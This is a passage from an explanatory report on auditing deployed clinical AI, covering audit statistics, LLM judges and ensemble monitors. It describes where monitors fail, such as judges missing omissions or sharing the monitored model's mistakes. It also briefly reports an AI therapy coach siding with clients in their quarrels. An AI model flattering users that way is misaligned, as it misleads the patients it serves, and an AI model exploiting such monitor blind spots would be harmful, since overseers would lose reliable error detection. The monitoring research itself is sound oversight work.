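A kappa of 0.22 is low. The Penda raters found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, so two physicians who marked errors at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The actual pairs of raters agreed about 61% of the time, despite training and worked examples. Agreement was much better on the final diagnosis, which raters could compare with a documented answer, but poor on harm, which matters most for a safety indicator.

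Noisy ratings can still reveal a real improvement. Suppose that the true error rate falls from 40% to 30%, and that raters recognise 70% of errors but also wrongly object to 30% of sound decisions. The error rate they report will fall from 46% to 42%. With enough ratings, a hospital could detect that change, but it is less than half the true improvement, and both reported rates are too high.

This works only if the raters' error stays constant. If they become more lenient because the notes are longer or better written, they may report an improvement that didn't happen. A hospital that replaces half its panel between two audits has a similar problem, which it could reduce by having the new members also rate some of the old cases.

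### When the reviewer is wrong

Counting disagreements as AI errors becomes more misleading as the AI improves. If an AI and a physician each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases, and the physician will be wrong in half of those. If a new version of the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, they will disagree in 6.8% of cases, and the physician will be wrong in about seven out of ten of those. A perfect AI would still disagree with the physician in 5% of cases, all of which would be counted as AI errors.

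When physicians disagree with an AI's recommendation, it can be hard to tell whether they are right. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed an AI's recommendations about breathing support. They found 95% of the recommendations consistent with clinical guidelines but agreed with only 65%. Some of the disagreement was clearly justified, since the AI's explanation contained incorrect content in three cases and lacked important information in six. In other cases, the guideline may not have suited the patient, or the physician may have been wrong to depart from it. The review covered only about 20 cases, too few to show which was more common.

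Agreement with several physicians doesn't prove that an AI is right either. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. On whether the history contained an error, the models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another (0.28 and 0.31, compared with 0.26). A model could achieve this by giving the most common opinion, including any mistake that most physicians share. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did, with about 20% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an AI had already checked the notes of clinicians using AI Consult.

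When the AI and the physician disagree, it is better to show both answers to a third expert without revealing which came from the AI, or to wait for a test result that establishes the correct answer. A hospital should also do this for a sample of cases in which they agreed.

### Unsafe steps towards a correct diagnosis

Checking only an AI system's final answer can miss dangerous decisions it made earlier. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases to AI systems in stages: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American admissions from a research database, and 108 written teaching cases. At each stage, the AI saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. Seven systems were tested on the Chinese cases and four on the others, and none of their decisions affected a patient.

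A language model scored every decision, and clinicians then rescored a sample of 300 sequences, each containing all of one system's decisions on one case. Three people scored each decision, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it could credibly have led to clinically significant harm, such as a dangerous delay in treatment.

Among the Chinese cases in which the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55% of sequences included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 43% to 67%). The share was 76% for the American admissions and 40% for the teaching cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of the Chinese cases, but 35% of those sequences included an unsafe step. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. A hospital that tracked only final diagnoses would count all of these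 sequences as successes.

The 55% reflects raters' judgements of unsafe decisions, not injuries to patients, and it depends partly on how many decisions each case required. If each of four independent decisions had a 25% chance of being unsafe, about 68% of sequences would include at least one unsafe decision. Length doesn't fully explain the figure, though, because 40% of the sequences with an acceptable diagnosis already included an unsafe decision within the first two intermediate stages. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, so hindsight may have influenced them even though they were instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The audit didn't score the hospital doctors' own decisions in the same way, so it can't show whether the AI was more dangerous than they were.

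The second part of the audit tested what happens after a correction. The researchers took 150 cases in which the language model had found an error, and let the same AI continue from the first error with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback to the AI | Original error resolved at the next stage | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 16% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 25% | 20% |
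| A correction with clinical reasons | 74% | 30% |

Simply rejecting the AI's decision was hardly better than giving no feedback. A reasoned correction resolved about 50 more errors per 100 than no feedback did, but new problems followed in 14 more cases. Correcting the AI is still much better than leaving it alone, but an indicator that counts every correction as an error averted will overstate the gain in safety.

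Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections add risk because the AI keeps applying advice that was right when it received it but is out of date once new results arrive. That probably explains only part of the effect. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection, which accounts for just over a third of the difference in new problems between the two. Raters also judged that 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk.

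These results may not apply directly to a doctor who corrects an AI on a ward, because a model drafted the corrections and clinicians confirmed that the original decision was an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, new problems were still 11 percentage points more common after a correction than after a rejection alone. For an AI that makes a series of decisions, it therefore seems sensible to check the next few decisions after each correction and count any new errors as well as the one it fixed.

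### Why measure the process at all?

Expert judgement is imperfect, but indicators that count only what happens to patients are slow to show a change because serious harm is rare. At Penda, a few thousand ratings were enough to detect a 13% reduction in treatment errors because the raters found so many errors. A single clinic might need decades of data on deaths or hospital admissions to detect a similar improvement.

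Harm can also appear long after a study ends. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whom a Penda clinician was about to treat for a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have been no worse 14 days later, and his case would not have counted as a treatment failure in a trial like Penda's.

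Even when a patient dies, the cause may be unclear. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. A death rate would include this case but couldn't show whether the alerts had failed to appear, the clinician had ignored them, or the infant would have died anyway.

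Patients' own reports are not always a better guide either. In the 2025 study, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (8% compared with 12%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. If Penda had used visits to other clinics as its safety indicator, inappropriate prescriptions would have seemed to improve care.

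These are good reasons to measure the process of care, but they don't make every expert rating a valid measure of safety. A process measure is most trustworthy when other evidence already links the error to harm, as with giving penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A general score for note quality has no such link, and the Penda trial was too small to establish one. Hospitals could test for a link by pooling their results, if they define errors and follow up patients in the same way.

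## How much expert review does it take to find a rare failure?

An audit that finds no serious errors doesn't prove that the AI makes none. It only rules out error rates so high that reviewers would almost certainly have come across an error. Suppose that a share *r* of outputs contain a serious error, and that one output's being wrong makes the next no more likely to be wrong. The chance that *n* outputs in a row are all sound is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of *r* that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

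upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The limit is about 3% for 100 clean cases, the number of conversations in the Boston pilot. For 250 clean cases, the number of patients in the first phase in Utah, it is 1.2%, or one serious error per 83 patients. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 250 clean cases can't show that.

The formula assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). If *d* is 50%, the error rate could still be as high as 2.4% after 250 clean reviews. If the hospital knows only that *d* is between 40% and 80%, the limit could be anything from 1.5% to 3%.

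The evidence is also weaker when cases are related. Suppose the 250 cases come from 50 patients with five renewals each, and an AI that misjudges a patient once does so all five times. The hospital then has only 50 independent cases, and the limit is nearly 6%.

To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 outputs, reviewers need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no serious errors. A system with a true rate of one in 3,000, three times better than required, would still have a 63% chance of failing this test. A plan that allows one error needs about 4,750 outputs to support the same conclusion, but it is less likely to reject a good system.

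### How large a sampled audit has to be

In a sampled audit, most errors never reach a reviewer. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a serious error and clinicians check a random 10% of outputs. On average, one output in 10,000 will both contain a serious error and be checked, so the AI must produce about 30,000 outputs for clinicians to have a 95% chance of checking at least one serious error.

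| Share of outputs checked | Outputs that must pass | Outputs reviewed | Serious errors expected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 | 60 |

If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, every figure in the last three columns doubles. With a 10% sample, the system must produce 60,000 outputs.

The clinicians have to read 3,000 outputs whatever share they check, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If they check a smaller share, reaching 3,000 takes longer, and more patients are exposed to errors in the meantime. The planned third phase in Utah, which would sample 5–10%, corresponds to the lower two rows.

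Finding out whether a rare error is becoming more common takes far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, clinicians would have to review about 18,500 outputs before the change and another 18,500 after it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take only about 340 in each period. A single hospital can therefore track common errors but probably not rare ones, and using the common errors as a guide to the rare ones assumes that the two rise and fall together.

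### Checking risky cases more often

Clinicians can find more errors in the same time if they concentrate on risky outputs. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, and 1,000 of them are high-risk because they concern drugs such as blood thinners. Eight of the high-risk outputs and two of the other 9,000 contain a serious error. Clinicians have time to review 1,000 outputs. A simple random sample gives them a 65% chance of seeing at least one error. If they instead review 500 chosen at random from each group, the chance is over 99%.

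The sample now contains far too many high-risk outputs to represent the whole. On average, reviewers will see about four errors, and dividing four by 1,000 gives a rate of 0.4%, which is four times the true one. To correct this, the hospital counts each error as many times as the number of outputs that its review represents. Clinicians checked one in two high-risk outputs, so an error there counts as two. They checked one in 18 of the others, so an error there counts as 18. If they find four high-risk errors and no others, the estimate is

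(4 × 2 + 0 × 18) / 10,000 = 0.08%.

That estimate is close to the true 0.1%, but a single error found in the low-risk group would have raised it to 0.26%. The method is right on average, but one month's result can be far off. Even though the 500 reviews in the low-risk group found no errors, the error rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, or 54 errors a month.

Every output must have some chance of selection, and the hospital must know that chance. Clinicians should still review outputs that patients complain about, but they can't include them in this calculation, because nobody knows how likely a patient is to complain about an error.

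### False alarms and missed changes

Hospitals that audit AI outputs every month will sometimes see a bad month by chance. Suppose 5% of outputs normally contain an error, and clinicians review 200 a month. They will find ten errors on average, but 16 or more in about 4% of months. Sixteen errors seems a reasonable alarm threshold for the first year of use.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year without any change | Chance of noticing within a month if the error rate doubles | Chance of noticing within three months |
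|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 42% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 20 or more | 3% | 53% | 90% |

The higher threshold corrects for checking the data 12 times, but it may delay the hospital in noticing a real change. Sequential testing refers to any method that checks results as they arrive and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at a chosen level.

A cumulative sum chart is better than a monthly threshold at finding slow declines. Each month, the hospital subtracts a reference value, say 14, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. Months with 17, 18 and 17 errors would all stay under a threshold of 20, but the running total would climb to 3, 7 and then 10. The hospital can use simulations to choose an alert level that the total would rarely reach by chance.

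Checking repeatedly for a clean run can also make a bad system seem safe. Suppose a hospital plans to end full review after 300 clean outputs in a row, and restarts the count after every error. If 1% of outputs are wrong, each attempt has only a 5% chance of reaching 300, but the chance that at least one of 14 attempts will succeed is about even. The hospital would eventually reach 300 at almost any error rate. The limit of 3/*n* is valid only if the hospital fixes *n* in advance and counts all the errors.

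In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace sporadic manual checks with formal tests. A hospital would first decide how large a drop in performance it can tolerate. It would then test whether performance has fallen by more than that since launch, with stated probabilities of raising a false alarm and of detecting a real decline. A second test would compare current performance with a fixed minimum. A third would check for changes in where errors occur, which an average can hide.

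It is hard to disagree that a monitoring plan should state its error rates, but the guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution;
- the hospital can find out the right answer for enough of them;
- it has set a clinically sensible margin beforehand;
- the AI is a predictive model, not one that writes text or talks to patients.

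Hospital data often violate the first assumption. Dolin and colleagues criticise a rival method because patients' data are correlated over time and within hospitals, but much the same objection applies to their own tests. They leave these correlations to future work and mention repeated looks at the data only briefly.

They also suggest saving effort by having experts label the cases the model is least certain about. That should uncover many errors, but the model can also be confident and wrong, so the hospital would still need experts to label a random sample of the confident cases.

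### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

These calculations matter most when an AI acts without routine human review. Several companies sell software that can identify normal chest X-rays. If the software also reports them, radiologists have more time for the abnormal ones. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals then lose their usual discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists' reports. They propose that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. Incident reports alone would probably not be enough to find rare failures.

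British law currently prohibits such autonomous reporting, since a human must sign off each report. Nash and colleagues also note that experts have no agreed definition of a "normal" X-ray, which makes any audit harder to interpret. For example, AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a test in Birmingham in which researchers compared the program ChestLink with clinicians' reports on past X-rays. ChestLink called 9,821 of them normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these (4.3%), but the researchers considered only 15 (0.15%) clinically significant. The error rate is about 28 times higher if every reported abnormality counts as an error than if only the clinically significant ones do.

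Even a well-defined error rate among "normal" results can mislead when disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, two of which covered more than a million X-rays each. The reviewers reconstructed the counts below from published accuracy figures.

| | Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | Several sites, India |
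|---|---|---|
| X-rays the AI called normal | 936,252 | 1,010,825 |
| Of these, abnormal | 749 (0.08%) | 1,011 (0.10%) |
| Share of all abnormal X-rays that the AI missed | 3.8% | 33% |

An audit of the "normal" results would make the two systems look almost equally safe, although the Indian one missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. Its error rate among those results was low mainly because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. To work out what share of abnormal X-rays the AI missed, a hospital therefore also has to count the ones it correctly passed on to a radiologist.

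In breast screening, misses can be even rarer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that an AI in Germany tagged 262,055 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them and found that 45 of the women had cancer, or about one in 5,800. If radiologists had stopped reading these examinations, an audit would have needed a random sample of about 17,500 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the cancers.

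Small clinics can't review this many cases alone. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a clinic in Singapore that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. A 10% sample would include at most 45 a month, so reviewing 3,000 would take at least five and a half years. Instead, a radiologist reports every X-ray by the next day, which suits a clinic of this size better than sampling. The clinic's doctors can act immediately on X-rays that the AI classifies as normal, before the radiologist reports them.

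### An eye-screening audit in India

One of the best published audits of a deployed system comes from southern India, where Google's ARDA software has screened more than 600,000 people with diabetes for eye disease. ARDA grades photographs of the retina and refers patients who may need treatment. Some sites were diabetes clinics where patients got only the photograph and ARDA's grade, without a full eye examination.

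*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team randomly selected about 400 images each quarter from all users of the software. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 Indian sites between 2019 and mid-2023, fewer than 1% of those screened.

The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages, in 146 images. ARDA graded four of these as moderate, but it refers moderate cases too, so it would have referred all 146 patients. It failed to refer about 15 (3.7%) of the 398 patients with sight-threatening disease, a wider category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

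The result for severe disease is very good, but its precision depends on a sample of 146 patients, not 4,537. With no missed referrals among those 146, the true share missed could still be up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. If the true share were 2%, it would have missed about 450 more.

The published images include only about eight severe cases per quarter, so even if ARDA referred all eight, it could still be missing up to 31% of such patients. The quarterly audit could therefore detect a collapse in performance, but detecting a modest decline would take years.

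The analysis also included only images on which the three ophthalmologists reached a consensus. This makes the reference standard more reliable but probably excludes some of the hardest images, on which ARDA may also do worse. Employees of Google and its sister company Verily took part in the study. The study is still a useful example for other companies because the sample was random and the audit continued for years after launch.

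### Skin-cancer triage in England

DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and can recommend that a patient go home without seeing a dermatologist. Its early use shows how a hospital might decide when to stop reviewing every case. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports results from two English hospitals where a dermatologist reviewed every patient DERM would have discharged.

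With the first version, 12 of 1,561 such patients had skin cancer. With the second, doctors found no cancers among 1,783 patients, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.17% if the dermatologists missed nothing. Most of the patients they agreed to discharge had no biopsy, so the main evidence against missed cancers is that none of the patients had yet returned with skin cancer.

Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, concluded that the review of low-risk lesions could end. They suggest that companies wait until a system has met its targets for at least six months at two or more sites. The number of cancers would be a better criterion than the number of months. At the smaller hospital, the second version recognised all 18 melanomas, but its true detection rate could still be only 85%. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the company's target, the system would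 have to recognise 59 melanomas in a row. The two hospitals together had 76, enough to meet the target for melanoma but not to show that the system met it at each hospital.

A later study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), covered the first three months of DERM's use at another English hospital. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 cases with an AI diagnosis and found four cancers that DERM had called benign, none of them melanomas. That is a rate of 1.3% (95% interval about 0.4% to 3.3%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from zero in 1,783. Hospitals can adjust how cautious DERM is, and the patients and software version may also have differed. For these reasons, a clean record at one hospital can't replace an audit at another.

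The largest dataset, of 116,419 lesions, comes from the manufacturer. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that 99.5% of the lesions DERM called benign were not cancer, and 99.9% were not melanoma. A dermatologist reviewed every lesion, which is a strength, but 22% of the lesions had no confirmed outcome.

High percentages for ruling out melanoma are less impressive than they sound. In NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), the proposed benchmark is 99%, slightly above the 98.9% that dermatologists achieved in earlier studies. But only 2.1% of the lesions with outcomes in the manufacturer's data were melanomas, so a program that called every lesion benign would have scored 97.9%. The share of melanomas that DERM catches is a more demanding test.

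Patients with darker skin need separate attention because skin cancer is rarer among them. In the 2023 results, only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest skin types. Three were cancers or precancerous growths, and DERM correctly referred all three, which rules out only a detection rate below 37%. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that clinicians continue to review every patient with black or brown skin for three years, even at hospitals that otherwise let DERM work alone. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, this typically affects 2–4% of patients. Reviewing all of them adds little work, and a 10% sample would hardly ever include a cancer.

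For everyone else, a hospital that stops reviewing each discharge needs to review a random sample. If one in 200 lesions that DERM classifies as benign is a cancer, as the manufacturer's figures imply, dermatologists would have to review about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For melanoma, at one in 1,000, they would have to review about 3,000. Thomas and colleagues also recommend searching for patients who return with the same lesion. That search can include every discharged patient, but patients with a slow-growing cancer may not return for years, and some will go to a different hospital.

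## Can software do part of the monitoring?

Clinicians can't read everything that clinical AI writes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. At five minutes a note, checking them all would take about 2,000 clinicians working full time.

Because clinicians have limited time, some hospitals and companies have software check every output and have clinicians check the software. A simple rule can catch a dose above a fixed limit. Deciding whether a note leaves out something important takes interpretation, so developers use an automated judge, a model that scores another AI system's outputs, usually against a rubric that clinicians wrote.

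### Building an automated judge

The Mayo Clinic's chatbot AIVA answers patients' questions about preparing for and recovering from medical procedures. A study from the clinic, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), describes an LLM built to judge those answers.

The initial rubric was a decision tree. The judge first decides whether AIVA should answer the question. If so, the answer must be accurate, complete and safe. If not, AIVA should decline or redirect the patient. The judge receives the question, AIVA's answer, the type of procedure and approved clinical guidance.

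Two physicians then put 132 invented questions to AIVA and classified the answers. Where the judge's classifications differed from theirs, the team revised the judge's instructions. The team then froze the instructions, which matters because a judge tuned on its own test cases will look better than it is.

Finally, the team tested the judge on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled their disagreements by discussion, bringing in a third physician if necessary.

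| | Judge flagged the answer | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians considered it wrong** | 322 | 35 | 357 |
| **Physicians considered it right** | 50 | 878 | 928 |
| **Total** | 372 | 913 | 1,285 |

The judge flagged 322 of the 357 wrong answers (a sensitivity of 90%) and passed 878 of the 928 right answers (a specificity of 95%). The paper swaps these two terms because it treats a right answer as the positive result. Half of the false alarms were answers that the judge flagged as incomplete or too general but the physicians accepted.

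This is a strong result, though it comes from one chatbot in one health system, and the judge did not affect patients' care. Collaco and colleagues also did well to publish the full table, because overall agreement can hide the errors that matter. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a judge can agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes and still miss all five unsafe ones. They cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judges.

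Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, so the developer has to choose the threshold below which an output is flagged. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and no threshold can reliably separate good outputs from bad ones if the judge gives both similar scores. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that looked for missing information in chatbots' answers to patients. Showing one judge some examples and telling it to search for omissions raised the share of incomplete answers it caught from 27% to 68%. But the published figures imply that false alarms also rose, from roughly 9% to 47% of the complete answers, so the judge was flagging more answers of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

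### From flags to an error rate

Like an override rate, the share of outputs that a judge flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

At Mayo, the judge flagged 28.9% of the answers and the physicians considered 27.8% wrong. The figures are close only because the 50 false alarms roughly balance the 35 misses. If AIVA improved so that only 5% of its answers were wrong, the same judge would flag 9.6%, nearly twice the true rate.

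Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It rearranges the equation above:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 6% of outputs as wrong, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true error rate is then 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. Of 1,000 outputs, 39 are wrong, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct ones, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

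When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the hospital estimated the 97% specificity from 500 correct outputs, of which the judge flagged 15, the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 98%. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.3%, even if the hospital knew the sensitivity exactly. Raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% changes the estimate only from 4.5% to 3.4%.

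A hospital with few errors should therefore have clinicians label many correct outputs too. Lee and colleagues propose labeling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels produce an interval ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate of 4%.

The correction still works if the AI's error rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change if the AI starts to make different kinds of errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one model's calibration for another without justification, so a hospital that compares two versions of a drafting tool should have clinicians label outputs from both. A negative result can be a sign that the judge's sensitivity or specificity has changed.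 If the judge in the example flagged only 2% of a large batch, the formula would give −1.3%, and the most likely explanation would be that the judge's specificity was no longer 97%.

### Errors that judges overlook

LLM judges are much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the original. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for copies with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for those with a fact removed.

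An omission is harder for the judge to catch than an invented symptom because it leaves no sentence in the note to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They tried this as a series of separate checks and as a single instruction, but both versions still missed most of the omissions.

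| What the judge had to find | Source | Flawed outputs it flagged | Sound outputs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about procedures | Collaco and colleagues | 90% | 5% |
| Omissions in notes, separate checks | Fox and colleagues | 25% | 3% |
| Omissions in notes, single instruction | Fox and colleagues | 37% | 6% |
| Incomplete answers to patients, GPT-5 Mini | DeLucia and colleagues | 93% | About 89% |

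(The last figure follows from the published precision and recall.)

The share of notes a judge flags can look plausible even when the judge has this weakness. If 10% of notes omitted something important, the single-instruction judge would flag 9.3% of all notes, which is close to the true rate. But 60% of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 63% of the flawed notes.

A judge may be right to flag an answer but give the wrong reason. DeLucia and colleagues found that when clinicians and a judge both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only 24.6% of the time. A team that fixed only what the judge named would often fail to address the clinicians' concern.

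Fox and colleagues (Fox works for the AI-evaluation company Composo) cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians miss many of both, but they may notice some omissions that a software judge doesn't.

### A coaching service with 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored 352,649 conversations over ten months. Three of the five authors work for the company, and all the results come from the company.

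Monitoring of the coach has three layers. Before launch, psychologists write the coach's instructions and test cases. During a conversation, a second model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the patient's therapist. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers review some of them. They give priority to safety events and look more often at low-scoring or unusually long conversations, but also read a random sample of conversations that the model didn't flag.

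The clinicians found problems that the company could fix. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the team adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels with others. The team traced this partly to the amount of earlier conversation the coach was given, and reduced that amount.

Clinicians judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which conversations to read first, but the fourfold difference doesn't show how many poor conversations go unflagged. At that ratio, the model would catch only 31% of the poor conversations if it flagged 10% of all conversations, and 63% if it flagged 30%. Scult and colleagues don't report what share the model flagged or how many conversations clinicians read. If the clinicians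 could see the scores, the factor of four may be too high.

Hippocratic AI describes a similar arrangement for its phone agent in a company report, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026). Automated raters trained on clinicians' labels score every call. People also check every field of the forms the agent fills in, for a random 2.5% of calls. They corrected 0.12% of the fields in one period and 0.17% in another. The random sample makes these checks better evidence than the automated scores, but they cover only the forms, so they can't support the company's separate claim of a 99.9% clinical safety score.

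### Five models that check a sixth

Models other than language models can also do the monitoring. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford describe a monitor they built for commercial software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Hospitals can't inspect how such software works, so the team trained five other models to do the same job, using up to 18,370 labelled scans. If all five agree with the commercial AI, the radiologist can have more confidence in its answer. If few or none agree, the monitor's advice is to rely on her usual reading of the scan.

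The team tested this on 2,919 stored scans:

| | Commercial AI was right | Commercial AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All five models agreed with it** | 1,479 | 138 |
| **At least one disagreed** | 848 | 454 |

Fang and colleagues stress that the monitor and the AI failed together on only about 4% of scans. But all five models shared the AI's mistake on 23% of the 592 scans it got wrong. Unanimous agreement with the AI was still informative, because the AI was wrong in 8.5% of those cases compared with 20% overall. The shared mistakes mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood. These are hard for radiologists too, and a reassuring signal could lead them to look less carefully.

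The value of a warning depends on how common bleeding is. For scans that the AI called clear, warnings could raise accuracy by a relative 3.4% where 30% of patients had a bleed, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. Where only 5% had one, the relative gain was 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags, which nobody has tested in live care. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race.

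The same problem may affect the Mayo judge, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind AIVA. Collaco and colleagues gave the judge a separate knowledge base, but an error in the model itself could still lead AIVA to give a wrong answer and the judge to pass it. Using several judges from different companies is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is limited. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric system in which a panel of models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

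### Monitoring without the right answers

FAMOS, a monitoring service from the British company Newton's Tree, needs no expert labels because it looks for changes in the images that go into an AI, the findings that come out, and how often clinicians accept them. The service is "federated", meaning that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in a simulated deployment, with 1,462 real chest X-rays from the archives of two British hospital trusts. Several of the paper's authors work for Newton's Tree.

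At the first trust, FAMOS marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had a problem with image quality, such as a badly positioned patient. The count of 78 mostly reflects the cut-off, which the team set close to the 90th percentile of the same X-rays. A cut-off set this way would mark a little under 10% of almost any batch.

Clinicians' agreement with the AI stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70% to a little over 80% across ten sessions. Luis and colleagues rightly say they can't tell whether the clinicians had learned when to rely on the AI or had stopped checking it. Telling these apart would take an independent reading of the X-rays, so FAMOS can indicate when to call in experts but can't replace them.

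During the trial, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second trust's records, so that trust's results on images and AI findings were lost. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow decline has to keep its data for longer than 30 days.

### When the judge changes

A judge's scores can shift while the system it monitors stays the same. If an update lowers the specificity of the judge in the earlier example from 97% to 95%, the judge will flag 7.9% of outputs instead of 6%. A hospital that still uses the old calibration will calculate an error rate of 6.4%, although the true rate is still 3.9%.

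Small changes to a judge's instructions can have large effects on its verdicts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, found that changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

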